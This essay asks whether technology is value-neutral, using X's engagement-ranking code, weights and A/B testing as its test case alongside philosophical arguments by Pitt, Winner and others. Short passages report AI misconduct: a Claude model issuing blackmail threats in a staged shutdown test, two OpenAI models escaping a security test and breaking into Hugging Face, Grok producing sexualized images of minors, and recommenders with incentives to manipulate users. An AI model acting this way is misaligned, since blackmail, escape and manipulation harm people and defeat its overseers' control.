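# Is technology a neutral tool? The argument tested against recommender systems that optimize for engagement

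## How a recommender system gets its objective

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do. Recommender systems produce the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and the videos that YouTube suggests. The operator is the company that designs, runs and profits from the system. Most of these systems favor items likely to draw engagement, meaning user activity that the operator can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits.

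Many people accept the neutrality thesis, the view that artifacts have no values of their own and only people's uses of them are good or bad. Recommender feeds are an awkward test case for this view. Suppose a feed keeps putting angry posts at the top, although no engineer wrote a rule favoring anger, no manager asked for it, and users say they would rather see less of it. To work out who or what promoted the anger, one has to know how a feed is made, because the operator's staff write some parts of it and other parts come from a statistical model trained on users' behavior.

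### From candidates to a feed

Outsiders can describe the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, in more detail than that of any other platform. X published a large part of its code in 2023, updated it in September 2025, and began publishing a rewritten system in January 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the January release and a promise from Elon Musk, X's owner, to repeat it every four weeks. X (2026) describes the rewritten system in the documentation for its May release. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), an outside analysis of the previous version, traces each part of the finished feed back through some 615,000 lines of code to whatever produced it.

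No platform can run its best model on every post for every user, so a step that needs less computation first gathers candidate posts. X takes some from accounts the user follows and finds others through a similarity search across the whole platform. The search uses a "two-tower" model, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls the standard design today. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total indicates a likely match. The 2025 version gathered about 1,700 candidates per request and used about 35 sources just for posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and anything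 older than 48 hours.

The system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. X's ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the Grok-1 language model. It takes in the user's recent likes, replies, shares and other actions, and outputs fifteen probabilities for each candidate, one for each action the user might take. X wants eleven of these actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author. The other four are pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

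The system then combines the fifteen probabilities into one score and sorts the candidates by it, with some adjustments. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. When an author appears more than once, each further post counts for half as much as the one before, down to a minimum of a quarter. Another component moves similar posts apart, and here X knowingly accepts slightly lower scores in exchange for variety. Finally, the system removes spam and gore and inserts advertisements.

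As the user scrolls, the system logs what happens, and those logs become the training data for the next version of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the result as a closed loop and point out that the logs are a skewed record of taste. They don't distinguish a user who ignored a post about gardening from one who never saw it, and posts near the top get clicks partly because of their position. The user may change as well. De Pasquale and colleagues write this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)), meaning that the user's next state depends on the current state, x, and on what the system has just recommended, y. Engineers have not traditionally designed recommender systems to account for this, and they train models on the logs as if users didn't change.

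### The score

The step that combines the predictions is short enough to write out:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is a fixed weight for what that action is worth. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities from the weights, and this distinction matters most for the neutrality dispute. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be checked against what users go on to do. The weights are the platform's judgment, and data about users can't show that a reply deserves ten times the weight of a like.

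A small example shows how much can depend on one weight. It uses invented probabilities and counts only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 0.5. For replies, the table uses two weights that X has published, 5 in August 2026 and 13.5 in 2023.

| Post (invented) | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new dog | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
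| A jab at the user's football club | 4% | 2% | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 |

The dog ranks first at the lower reply weight and the jab ranks first at the higher one, with the order flipping at a weight of 8. The user, the posts and the model's forecasts are the same in both columns. The formula has no term for football or insults, so an engineer could raise the reply weight hoping for more conversation and get more jabs.

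The real list of weights is longer. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists weights from the configuration that X released on August 13, 2026. Reposting had a weight of 1, following the author 4, and replying, quoting or sending the post in a private message 5 each. Copying the post's link had a weight of 20. The negative weights were −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

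X calculates a post's score by multiplying each weight by the predicted probability that a particular user will react in that way. Readers instead treated the weights as points for each reaction, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be huge to have a noticeable effect on the score. In an invented example, a 5 percent chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, and a report chance a thousand times smaller subtracts about 0.012. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented the figures to marketers as points "per action", which invites the same mistake.

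Adding the weighted predictions together is also a design choice, and it means that enough expected likes can always make up for missing replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking and ran it in a simulation calibrated to posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in spread between posts that linked to low-credibility sites and posts that linked to credible ones, and some changes widened it. A rule that holds a post back until its predicted replies and quotes are high enough did narrow the gap. Li and Gao attribute this to low-credibility posts relying more on quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of it for low-credibility posts and 46 percent for high-credibility ones. Because this is a simulation of an older system, the size of any effect on X itself is unknown. Li and Gao also class replies as thoughtful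 engagement, which seems generous, since people also quarrel in replies. But the same trade-off between likes and replies exists in any weighted sum, and X kept the sum when it rewrote its system in 2026.

### A/B tests

If data about users cannot settle what a reply is worth, operators need another way to choose the number, and mostly they try several. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares what the groups do over days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Suppose a team raises the reply weight for 1 percent of users, and those users open the app 0.4 percent more often than the comparison group (these figures are also invented). If the team has agreed to judge versions by return visits, it gives the new weight to everyone and uses that version as the baseline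 for the next test.

X's code supports this kind of testing throughout. Most of the numbers in the 2025 version are named parameters, and Bekavac and Mayer found that X sets their actual values while the system runs and can give different values to different experiment groups. Two people may therefore be reading feeds from slightly different algorithms at the same time. One optional function also changes the ranking weights by a small random amount for each user each day. It is switched off in the released code, and we can only guess at its purpose, but an obvious use would be to compare many small changes in the weights at once. In the 2026 code, according to Antipov, a boost for posts by little-known authors also depends partly on the user's experiment group.

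The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user of the platform who follows the releases, lists five successive values for "not interested": −43.2 in August 2026, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, by early December, −55.72. This is one enthusiast's reading and deserves some caution. Still, the first two changes are each exactly ten percent, which looks like people adjusting the value by hand and watching what happens. A value learned from data would be unlikely to change in such round steps.

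A/B tests make it harder to say who chose what, because a team can adopt a change that improves the measured outcomes without knowing why it did. Suppose a retrained model brings users back more often because it is slightly better at finding arguments they will join. The team sees the rise in visits and approves the model without ever deciding to promote arguments. The test also acts as an objective above the formula, because the operator keeps the weights that raise whatever it measures in tests. If no one measures regret, a change that raises both visits and regret will pass. Outsiders can't easily tell what X counts as winning, because its 2025 release left out the experiment configurations.

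### What people still write by hand at X

X claims in its documentation to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A feature is a piece of information about a post, its author or the user that goes into the model, and a hand-engineered feature is one that a person designed and calculated for the purpose, such as a reputation score for authors. The claim therefore covers only how the model judges what is relevant to a user. The same documentation lists rules that people wrote, including a dozen filters with fixed jobs, the weighted sum, a penalty for repeated authors and an adjustment for posts by strangers.

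X continues to change its ranking rules. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a change in July 2026 to the order of the comments under a post. Antipov found a boost for little-known authors in the August configuration, with round numbers that somebody picked. It covers posts less than 24 hours old with fewer than 1,000 views, from authors with at most 1,000 followers, and lifts them to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

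The model has learned to predict what each user will do. The rules and weights are broadly the same for everyone, apart from experiments, so when two people see entirely different feeds on X, nearly all of the difference comes from whom they follow and what the networks have learned from their past behavior.

Which parts of a recommender are written by hand and which are learned can also change. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for users who followed the author and by 2 for users who did not. Anyone could read that rule and object to it. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 the multipliers no longer ran and the author's checkmark had become one of the inputs to the ranking model. That input may raise or lower a post's score. If paying authors still gained reach from it, the amount was not written in the code, and quite possibly no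 one at X knew it offhand.

Language models further blur the line between written rules and learned judgments. The 2025 code can attach labels from Grok, X's own language model, to each post, and four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. People wrote the filters, but Grok judges what counts as spam, and the release contains only the label's name, not a definition. Mick describes a case from late 2026 in which Grok labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies then stop counting toward the post's rank, although the final switch for this is not in the public code. The reply weight had presumably made fishing for replies worthwhile, and if the switch is on, staff have patched the formula with a written rule that relies on a learned label.

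Outsiders can check only some of this. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the code depended on something X had withheld, including the ranking model and the real values of 30 weights, which were all set to zero in the published files. An outsider in 2025 could therefore see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. The August 2026 release filled in the weights and added the code X uses to train Phoenix, with synthetic data for trying it out. The training method is now public, but the release does not show what X's model learned from real users' records, and nobody outside can confirm that X runs the code it published. Even so, Bekavac and Mayer call X the first of the very large platforms to publish its recommender code at this level of detail.

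### Intended goal, written objective and learned behavior

People tend to use "what the algorithm wants" to mean three different things. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to achieve. Executives and product managers set it, usually in words; X, for example, writes of finding content that is relevant to the user. The written objective is the measurable quantity that the system is trained or tuned to increase, and engineers and product staff set it. The learned behavior is what the trained system does. Nobody sets it directly; it results from the logs, the design of the model and the amount of training, and neither the intended goal nor the written objective fully determines it.

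X's written objective has several parts. The code trains Phoenix to match recorded behavior, so that when it predicts a 2 percent chance of a reply, about two in a hundred such users reply. A model can meet this accuracy target without steering anyone. The push toward engagement enters afterwards, when the system multiplies the predictions by the weights and sorts the results, and again when X uses an A/B test to decide which version to keep. Reinforcement learning, a different design, trains a system on the rewards from its own recommendations, sometimes over long stretches of a user's time. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this as largely experimental for recommenders and not yet widely deployed. Some of the more alarming arguments about feeds assume this design, so it helps to check which design an argument is about.

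*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains why a system's objective is not enough to predict its behavior. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would earn it more reward, or a lower error, in training. Their example is a recommender that draws people into a long series of videos, which they then finish because they have already spent hours on it. A system trained on engagement can have that incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data or training, or because training found another solution that worked well enough. Systems can also behave in ways that the objective alone would not lead anyone to expect. Language models trained to imitate internet text picked up manipulative ways of writing because the text contained them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that one has to look at the whole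 training setup, and they stress that unpredictable behavior does not release designers from responsibility for safety.

These terms help separate three possible explanations for the angry feed. Managers may have wanted heated debate without openly saying so, in which case the anger was part of the intended goal. They may have wanted conversation, but somebody gave replies a high weight, and angry posts happen to draw replies. Or the weights may have been harmless enough, but the model had learned from the logs that this user answers insults at eleven at night, even though he says he wants a calmer feed. All three look the same to the user. The operator can begin to tell them apart by experiment, for instance by cutting the reply weight for a random group and seeing whether their feeds become less angry.

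## The case that the tool is neutral and the operators are the danger

On one view, all three explanations for the angry feed trace back to people's decisions, and the software only did arithmetic. Managers set the goal and engineers set the weights. Even where the model learned from the logs to favor angry posts, staff chose to train it on those logs and to keep running it. A defender of the neutrality thesis can add that the same kind of network would rank library books or medical papers as readily as insults, and that staff can reorder a feed by changing a single weight.

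### Pitt's argument

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality thesis in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, argues against Pitt but credits him with the most thorough case for it. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and Miller suspects that the public and technology developers still commonly accept it partly because nobody has answered Pitt properly.

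Pitt writes, "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." This claim depends largely on how he defines a value. As a pragmatist, he thinks a distinction has meaning only if it makes some difference to people's lives. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, and the endorsement has to move them to act. For example, a woman who values quiet would rather live on a quiet street, so she signs a petition for speed bumps. The speed bump the council installs slows the traffic, but it doesn't prefer quiet streets and nothing moves it to act. On this definition only people can hold values, because only people endorse things and act on what they endorse.

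Pitt readily accepts that designers have values. He thinks every decision involves them, so a great many go into the making of any artifact. His point is that they stay with the designers, and he supports it by asking where in the object anyone could find them. Miller sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If an artifact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them from the artifact.
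2. People cannot identify values from artifacts.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

The words "trivial sense" rule out an easy reply. Planners, engineers and budget committees all make choices about a bridge, and those choices reflect their preferences. If every such preference counts as a value in the bridge, then saying that the bridge has values means little more than that people built it.

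Pitt tests this on a famous example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses specified low overpasses on Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Pitt asks his reader to point to the value in the drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives a number for the clearance, but it also gives many others, including the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and the others engineering. He finds only stone and pavement in the finished bridge, and asks what color the values are and how much they weigh.

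Pitt notes that historians dispute the story about Moses, but his argument would hold even if the story were true. Winner took the motive from Robert Caro's biography of Moses and could not have inferred it from the height of the bridges. A planner who only wanted to save money on stone might have built them to the same height and kept out the same buses. Pitt therefore attributes both the racism and the blame to Moses.

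Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain if it contained any. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see a step toward a professional career and the students see everything good about the place. It is hard to say which of these values the stadium itself would contain.

These questions apply fairly well to ranking systems. A reader of X's configuration could reasonably ask why the weight for reporting a post counts as a value when the age limit for posts is just a setting. Users, advertisers and X's staff also want different things from the same feed. Still, the weights are easier to interpret than an arrow on a blueprint, because each one is tied to a named reaction and the file exists to put some outcomes above others. Pitt could answer that the file records what X's staff endorse, much as a diary records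 what its writer thinks, and that it is still the staff who do the endorsing.

### AI as a tool that people control

Technologists who call AI a tool usually talk about who owns it and whether it has goals, and seldom discuss what a value is. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes both points in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He describes it as math and code, and says that it has no goals because it isn't alive and will no more come to life than a toaster will. The two dangers he accepts both come from whoever controls AI. The first, the only one he accepts from a list of five common fears, is that AI will help bad people do bad things. The second, which he adds himself, is that China's government will win the race for AI and use it to control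 populations.

He therefore argues that most bad uses of AI are already crimes, and that governments should prevent or prosecute those crimes, outlaw any new bad uses, and use AI for defense. He thinks banning the technology itself would require a world government that monitored every computer.

Andreessen's examples of bad uses are hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act, all of which somebody intends. He does write about harmful content on social media, but as a fight over censorship. The essay leaves out products that raise the number their owner cares about and, in doing so, have an effect the owner never considered. It doesn't help his case much that software has no wants, because multiplying, adding and sorting can fill a feed with angry posts without the feed being alive. The comparison with a toaster also fits poorly with his own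 forecast that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly called ChatGPT "clearly a tool" in 2024 and attributed the idea of AI as a creature to science fiction, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) compares AI with steam engines and electricity and expects it, like earlier technologies, to give people more capability and agency. In September 2026, however, he told Axios that "People should run the future, not AI," and called for caution because the models were improving so fast (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). By then two OpenAI models had left a sealed security test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as a University of Sydney article recounts. Andreessen had described AI as something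 people control, whereas Altman was now saying that people ought to control it, which can be true even if they don't.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. A feed with effects nobody asked for might cast some doubt on the description, but it would hardly weaken the prescription and might well strengthen it.

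The title of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'*, comes from a remark by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li's wording allows that tools have values, which come from humans, so it differs from the neutrality thesis despite sounding like it. Afifi-Sabet therefore takes the remark as a reminder about the people who build and deploy AI. Pitt would have to disagree with Li, because he thinks the values belong only to those people and not to the tools.

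### Blaming the user, blaming the machine

The slogan that people are the danger leaves open which people are meant. This question became practical in January 2026, when users were getting Grok, X's chatbot, to make sexualized images of women and children and post them on the platform. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported a backlash from governments around the world. X's safety team answered that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. One X user wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen, and Musk replied by repeating the warning to users, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). On January 14, Musk said that Grok makes images only when users request them and refuses to make illegal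 ones, as Tom's Guide reported in *I'm not aware of it*.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, reads this as a neutral-tool defense and answers it by listing decisions people at the company made. They gave Grok standing instructions that the words "teenage" and "girl" need not mean underage. They had software that recognized explicit images, and they used it to put a warning over the pictures when they could have blocked them. They also connected Grok to a social network that published its output directly. Salvaggio and X agree that Grok itself is not the culprit, but they disagree about whether the user or the company is responsible.

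A recommender is less like a pen than Grok is, because a person who wants a picture from Grok types a request, while a person who opens a feed requests nothing in particular and gets posts in an order that depends on the operator's predictions. The operator can still say that the feed only gives people what they have shown they want by clicking. That is a factual claim, and researchers can test it by separating the feed's influence from the user's choices.

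Around New Year, Grok's account had also posted an apology saying it deeply regretted one of the images. Users objected that an AI cannot feel regret or face consequences, as IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'*. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* criticized reporters who write that a chatbot "admits" anything. Within about two weeks, people had treated Grok both as a tool, like a pen, and as a person who could apologize. Both views made it easy to overlook the staff who had set it up.

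Some critics of the industry think that talking about machines as agents regularly lets companies avoid explaining their decisions. If people say "the algorithm" wanted outrage, nobody at the company has to explain why they chose its weights. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives the example of a test in which the AI company Anthropic supplied its model Claude Opus 4 with invented emails hinting that an engineer was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model produced blackmail threats, which the press dramatized, although staff had written the whole scenario. In a newsletter about the article, Salvaggio accuses companies of using their own ignorance about their models as evidence that they are right, that people should fear AI, or that nobody can regulate it properly. He grants that the precise mechanism inside a neural network is unknown, but says we do know that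 models write what they do because of the data.

That answer is correct for a feed, but limited. An operator may know that a model learned from clicks and still be unable to say which posts next month's version will favor. The critics have a stronger case about the parts that people set by hand. When staff adjust a weight, as X's seem to have done with the penalty for "not interested", it is misleading to say that "the algorithm wants" the change. When an effect came from training, the same phrase may be a clumsy way of saying that nobody asked for it, which can be true and still be a poor excuse.

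A contributor to the sociology site The Society Pages (2012) made the opposite charge, that saying "technology is neutral" or "guns don't kill people" is a way of deflecting moral and legal responsibility. Both sides can cite the Grok affair. But if a company can use either argument to avoid responsibility, we can't infer how the system works from the fact that one of them is convenient for the company.

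### Four claims in one slogan

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" runs several claims together, and so does the version about algorithms:

- Artifacts contain no values.
- Only people are morally responsible.
- Policy should govern uses and not tools.
- Harm comes mainly from operators who mean it or do not care.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Salvaggio, for example, denies that Grok is a neutral tool but still holds people responsible for it. Different kinds of evidence are also relevant to each claim.

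Pitt defends the claim about values in a way that makes it hard to disprove. If having a value means endorsing something, no discovery about an object could show that the object has one, and Miller complains that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under a broader definition, Miller suggests looking for a physical feature that an artifact needs for a value-laden function and that has no other reasonable justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, most philosophers in the field think that artifacts have functions which suit some goals better than others, and that this makes neutrality hard to maintain. An angry feed that nobody chose gives little support to either side. Pitt will find no value in it because no one endorsed the anger, and an opponent who searches the code for the designers' values won't find evidence that they valued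 anger.

A machine that could understand what it had done wrong and answer for it would cast doubt on the claim that only people can be morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher James Moor, whose "full ethical agents" would have traits such as consciousness, free will and intentionality. Nobody suggests that X's ranking model has these. An effect that nobody chose therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it does expose a gap in the slogan, because the claim doesn't imply that some person is responsible for every harm. An engineer may not have foreseen the effect or been free to prevent it.

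IBM drew a warning from the same premise in a 1979 training manual. It told staff that because "a computer can never be held accountable," a computer must never make a management decision. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, asks whether companies can still follow that advice. If choosing what each user sees next counts as a management decision, a large platform hardly follows it, because a recommender system makes that choice.

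The philosopher Andrew Feenberg points out in *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on Simon Fraser University's website, that the American gun lobby pairs its slogan with a policy. The National Rifle Association says that people do the killing and that there should be no gun control. The policy doesn't follow from the observation, since governments restrict dynamite without supposing that dynamite has values. Someone arguing against governing only uses would look for a case where that approach fails and a rule about the tool succeeds, and Feenberg mentions a good one. Refrigerators used to contain a gas that damaged the ozone layer. Households were using them as intended, so there was no misuse to forbid, and governments used a treaty to make manufacturers switch to another gas.

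This policy would also be harder to defend if tools changed the people who hold them. A commentator at Santa Clara University accepts that people kill people but argues that guns can habituate them to it. On this account, owning a gun can incline the owner to act in certain ways without compelling them. If it does, a law that applies only when the gun is used takes effect after that inclination has formed.

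It is unclear what counts as a use of a feed. The ranking is part of the tool for the person scrolling, but for the operator, running the ranking with a particular set of weights is one use of general-purpose software. Andreessen's advice to ban bad uses could therefore mean prosecuting people who post threats or, though he probably didn't intend this, forbidding X to reward replies so heavily.

The remaining claim, that harm comes mainly from operators who intend it or do not care, is about causes, and unchosen effects threaten it most directly. Internal documents could support it if they showed managers asking for angry feeds, or leaving them alone after a warning. Evidence that operators who took reasonable care kept producing harms they neither wanted nor expected would weaken it. The team in the earlier example approved a retrained model because it increased return visits, not knowing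 that arguments were bringing people back. Nobody in that example corresponds to the shooter in a shooting, since the team read a chart, the model was fitted to its logs, and no one wanted users to be angrier.

The same effect can start as evidence against the claim and later become evidence for it. In the first month, the team doesn't know what is causing the extra visits. Once a colleague traces them to quarrels, keeping the model is a decision. If the team is still running it a year later, "do not care" is a fair description. How the case counts therefore depends largely on when the team learned the cause, which the dates of internal memos can help establish.

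A defender could also save the claim by stretching "do not care" to cover every failure to foresee harm. Any harm would then prove that the operator was careless, and no evidence could count against the claim. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance what care would require. It might mean asking users what they regret as well as counting their visits, and withdrawing a new model if the answers get worse. We could then check whether operators who did all that still ended up with harmful feeds.

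It is also hard to tell whether the harm comes mainly from deliberate abuse. Fraud and influence campaigns leave accounts and payments that investigators can find, but an effect nobody chose might be a slight change of mood across a hundred million people, which nobody would notice without an experiment. A list of known harms will therefore tend to make deliberate abuse look like the larger share, even if it isn't.

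The answer matters most when a platform changes hands. If bad operators are the main cause of the anger in a feed, better ones should be able to fix it. But if the anger comes from approving whichever models bring people back, a kinder owner who still judges models by return visits will probably keep the angry posts, at least until somebody measures them.

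## The case that designers build values into the system

Critics of neutrality would say that a kinder owner who takes over the company and keeps judging models by return visits also inherits the values of earlier staff. Those staff decided that activity was worth more than calm and wrote that preference into the formula and the tests, where it stayed for later owners. The critics disagree with Pitt about whether people's values can remain in the things they make, but they don't claim that the software has wants of its own.

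### The bridges on Long Island

The position's most famous example, which Pitt attacked, is the low bridges Robert Moses supposedly used to keep buses off his parkways. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner counts about two hundred of them, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, and says most drivers who noticed the low clearance would think nothing of it. Miller explains that building might suit such a purpose better than legislating, because a law to keep Black visitors from the beaches would probably have met opposition, whereas a low bridge goes unnoticed.

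Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, separates this claim about design from the broader claim in Winner's essay that some technologies, such as nuclear power, require a certain social order whatever their designers intended. Joerges finds the bridges to be Winner's only immediately plausible case for the claim about design, so it matters whether the story about them is true.

Joerges traces the story to two conversations in Caro's biography of Moses, which was Winner's source. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled buying a yardstick, measuring eleven feet at the curb and realizing what Moses had done. Koppelman guessed the motive from the height, so Shapiro's account is the only direct evidence.

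Joerges also doubts that the bridges made much difference. Long Island already had a railroad and a dense network of ordinary roads, although Moses did veto a branch line to Jones Beach. Parkways across the country kept out buses and trucks, and engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied with an article that had a bus timetable at the back. They had considered publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", according to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing. They called the story an urban legend that nobody can settle. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) answered that Moses's intentions had never been the point. Joerges doubts that any artifact has power through its material form, and would look for that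 power in the words of the people who speak for the artifact.

In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the heights of the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that they averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet, and adds that Moses had copied the design from parkways in Westchester County. Four of the Southern State bridges had less than eight feet of clearance, compared with one on all three Westchester parkways. History News Network takes this to show that the story is true, but bridge heights alone can't show that.

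The measurements weaken the innocent explanations. The Westchester parkways also banned buses, so the ban explains why parkway bridges were low but not why Moses's were even lower. Low bridges would also keep buses out if a later official lifted the ban. Joerges mentions a parkway near Washington where bus companies had won an exception after long debate. A planner who feared the same on Long Island would have had a reason to build bridges too low for buses. That is speculation, though, and without Shapiro's account the unusually low bridges would not be enough to establish a motive.

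Pitt's argument doesn't depend on which of these histories is right, and his opponents don't need the story either. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that Pitt says artifacts *cannot* embody values, so the mere possibility of a bridge that embodies them would be enough to refute him.

### Finding a value in an object

Campanella's method is more useful against Pitt than the verdict on Moses is. Pitt asked how anyone could single out the clearance from all the other numbers in the drawing. Comparing the bridge with the bridges it was modeled on is a fairly principled way to do that, because a number that departs from the pattern needs an explanation, unlike a roadbed of the usual depth.

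Miller's test is whether an object has a feature that only a value-laden function would justify. City benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, nearly meet this test, though a council could say that the bars help older people stand up. The bridges are a harder case because thrift and landscaping might justify building them low, and Campanella's figures make those reasons less convincing without ruling them out. The test seems to give degrees of suspicion more often than a yes or no.

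Similarly, we can't tell why a feed's designers reward a behavior just from the weight they give it. X rewards lingering on a post. Its designers might have chosen that weight to hold users' attention for as long as possible, or because they thought lingering was a decent sign of interest.

Miller also defines a value more broadly than Pitt does, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. By that definition, the weights in a ranking formula are almost literally values, since all they do is rank. Pitt would call this the trivial sense of "value", and could still compare the file of weights to a diary.

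Miller's answer to the charge of triviality is roughly that values in technology matter because the material lasts longer than the people and opinions that shaped it. Unlike a diary in a drawer, the weights go on ordering feeds after the engineer who chose them has left. Nobody designing the New York subway today would leave out the elevators, but adding them now would mean digging up much of the system. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. Staff are often afraid to replace such systems because the old code contains years of small corrections whose reasons nobody remembers.

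Designers' values may persist in a recommender even though its settings are easier to change than a bridge. X has changed its weight for "not interested" several times within months, but other, less visible parts of the system last longer. X kept the weighted sum when it rewrote the system, and the logs may last too. If an old set of weights filled people's feeds with quarrels, the records of what they clicked reflect those feeds. A model trained on those records could still favor quarrels to some extent after staff have changed the weights.

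Value-sensitive design, an approach to engineering that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn helped to develop, is meant to make such choices explicit before a product ships. Designers deliberate about values and state them in the project's documents. Miller cites a game environment for teaching girls to program whose documents list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Northeastern University's introduction to the method uses a perhaps more typical example, a fitness app whose engineers write the interface in English and require an expensive phone and a smartwatch. The app excludes poor people and people who don't read English, though the engineers have nothing against either group.

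Pitt would say that the documents record the designers' values but don't show that the app itself has any. Miller agrees that the values aren't in the documents, but treats the documents as evidence about the product, just as a letter from Moses would have been evidence about the bridges. For feeds, the equivalent would be the companies' internal records of what they chose and why.

### Function and intention

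Heyndels also rejects neutrality but thinks Pitt could answer most of Miller's arguments. Miller says, for instance, that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and how it reflects headlights. Pitt can agree that a warning needs suitable metal and paint, and still hold that the same materials would work equally well for a different message.

Heyndels places Pitt's mistake earlier, when Pitt looks at a bridge and finds only stone and pavement. A description of mass, shape and position leaves out values, but it also leaves out what makes the thing a bridge. Cars and hammers, unlike boulders, can malfunction. To call a hammer a bad one, we need to know what hammers are for, and that depends on what people made them to do. Describing something as an artifact therefore already involves function and intention.

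Researchers routinely identify functions, as when biologists work out what a heart does for the body or historians work out what a planner wanted from a road. Once we know that a bench's function is to keep homeless people from sleeping on it, we can judge that function morally. Heyndels also thinks Pitt is wrong to define a value as an endorsement. Fairness is a value, and endorsing it means approving of it, so a machine that endorses nothing can still work for or against fairness.

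I suspect Pitt would grant that artifacts have functions but say that people supply those too. Heyndels makes this reply easier by accepting that the values in artifacts come from human intentions, or from a blameworthy failure to notice harm, and that humans are the ones responsible. Their disagreement is then partly about words. Miller thinks the choice of words matters because engineers who believe technology is neutral tend to leave the moral questions to users. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later admitted exploiting this attitude among the Reich's technicians.

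Heyndels goes further than Miller on unintended functions. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of belonging without anyone planning or noticing it, and this effect may be part of why the tribe keeps the pole. Sociologists can discover such a function by studying what the object does and why it persists.

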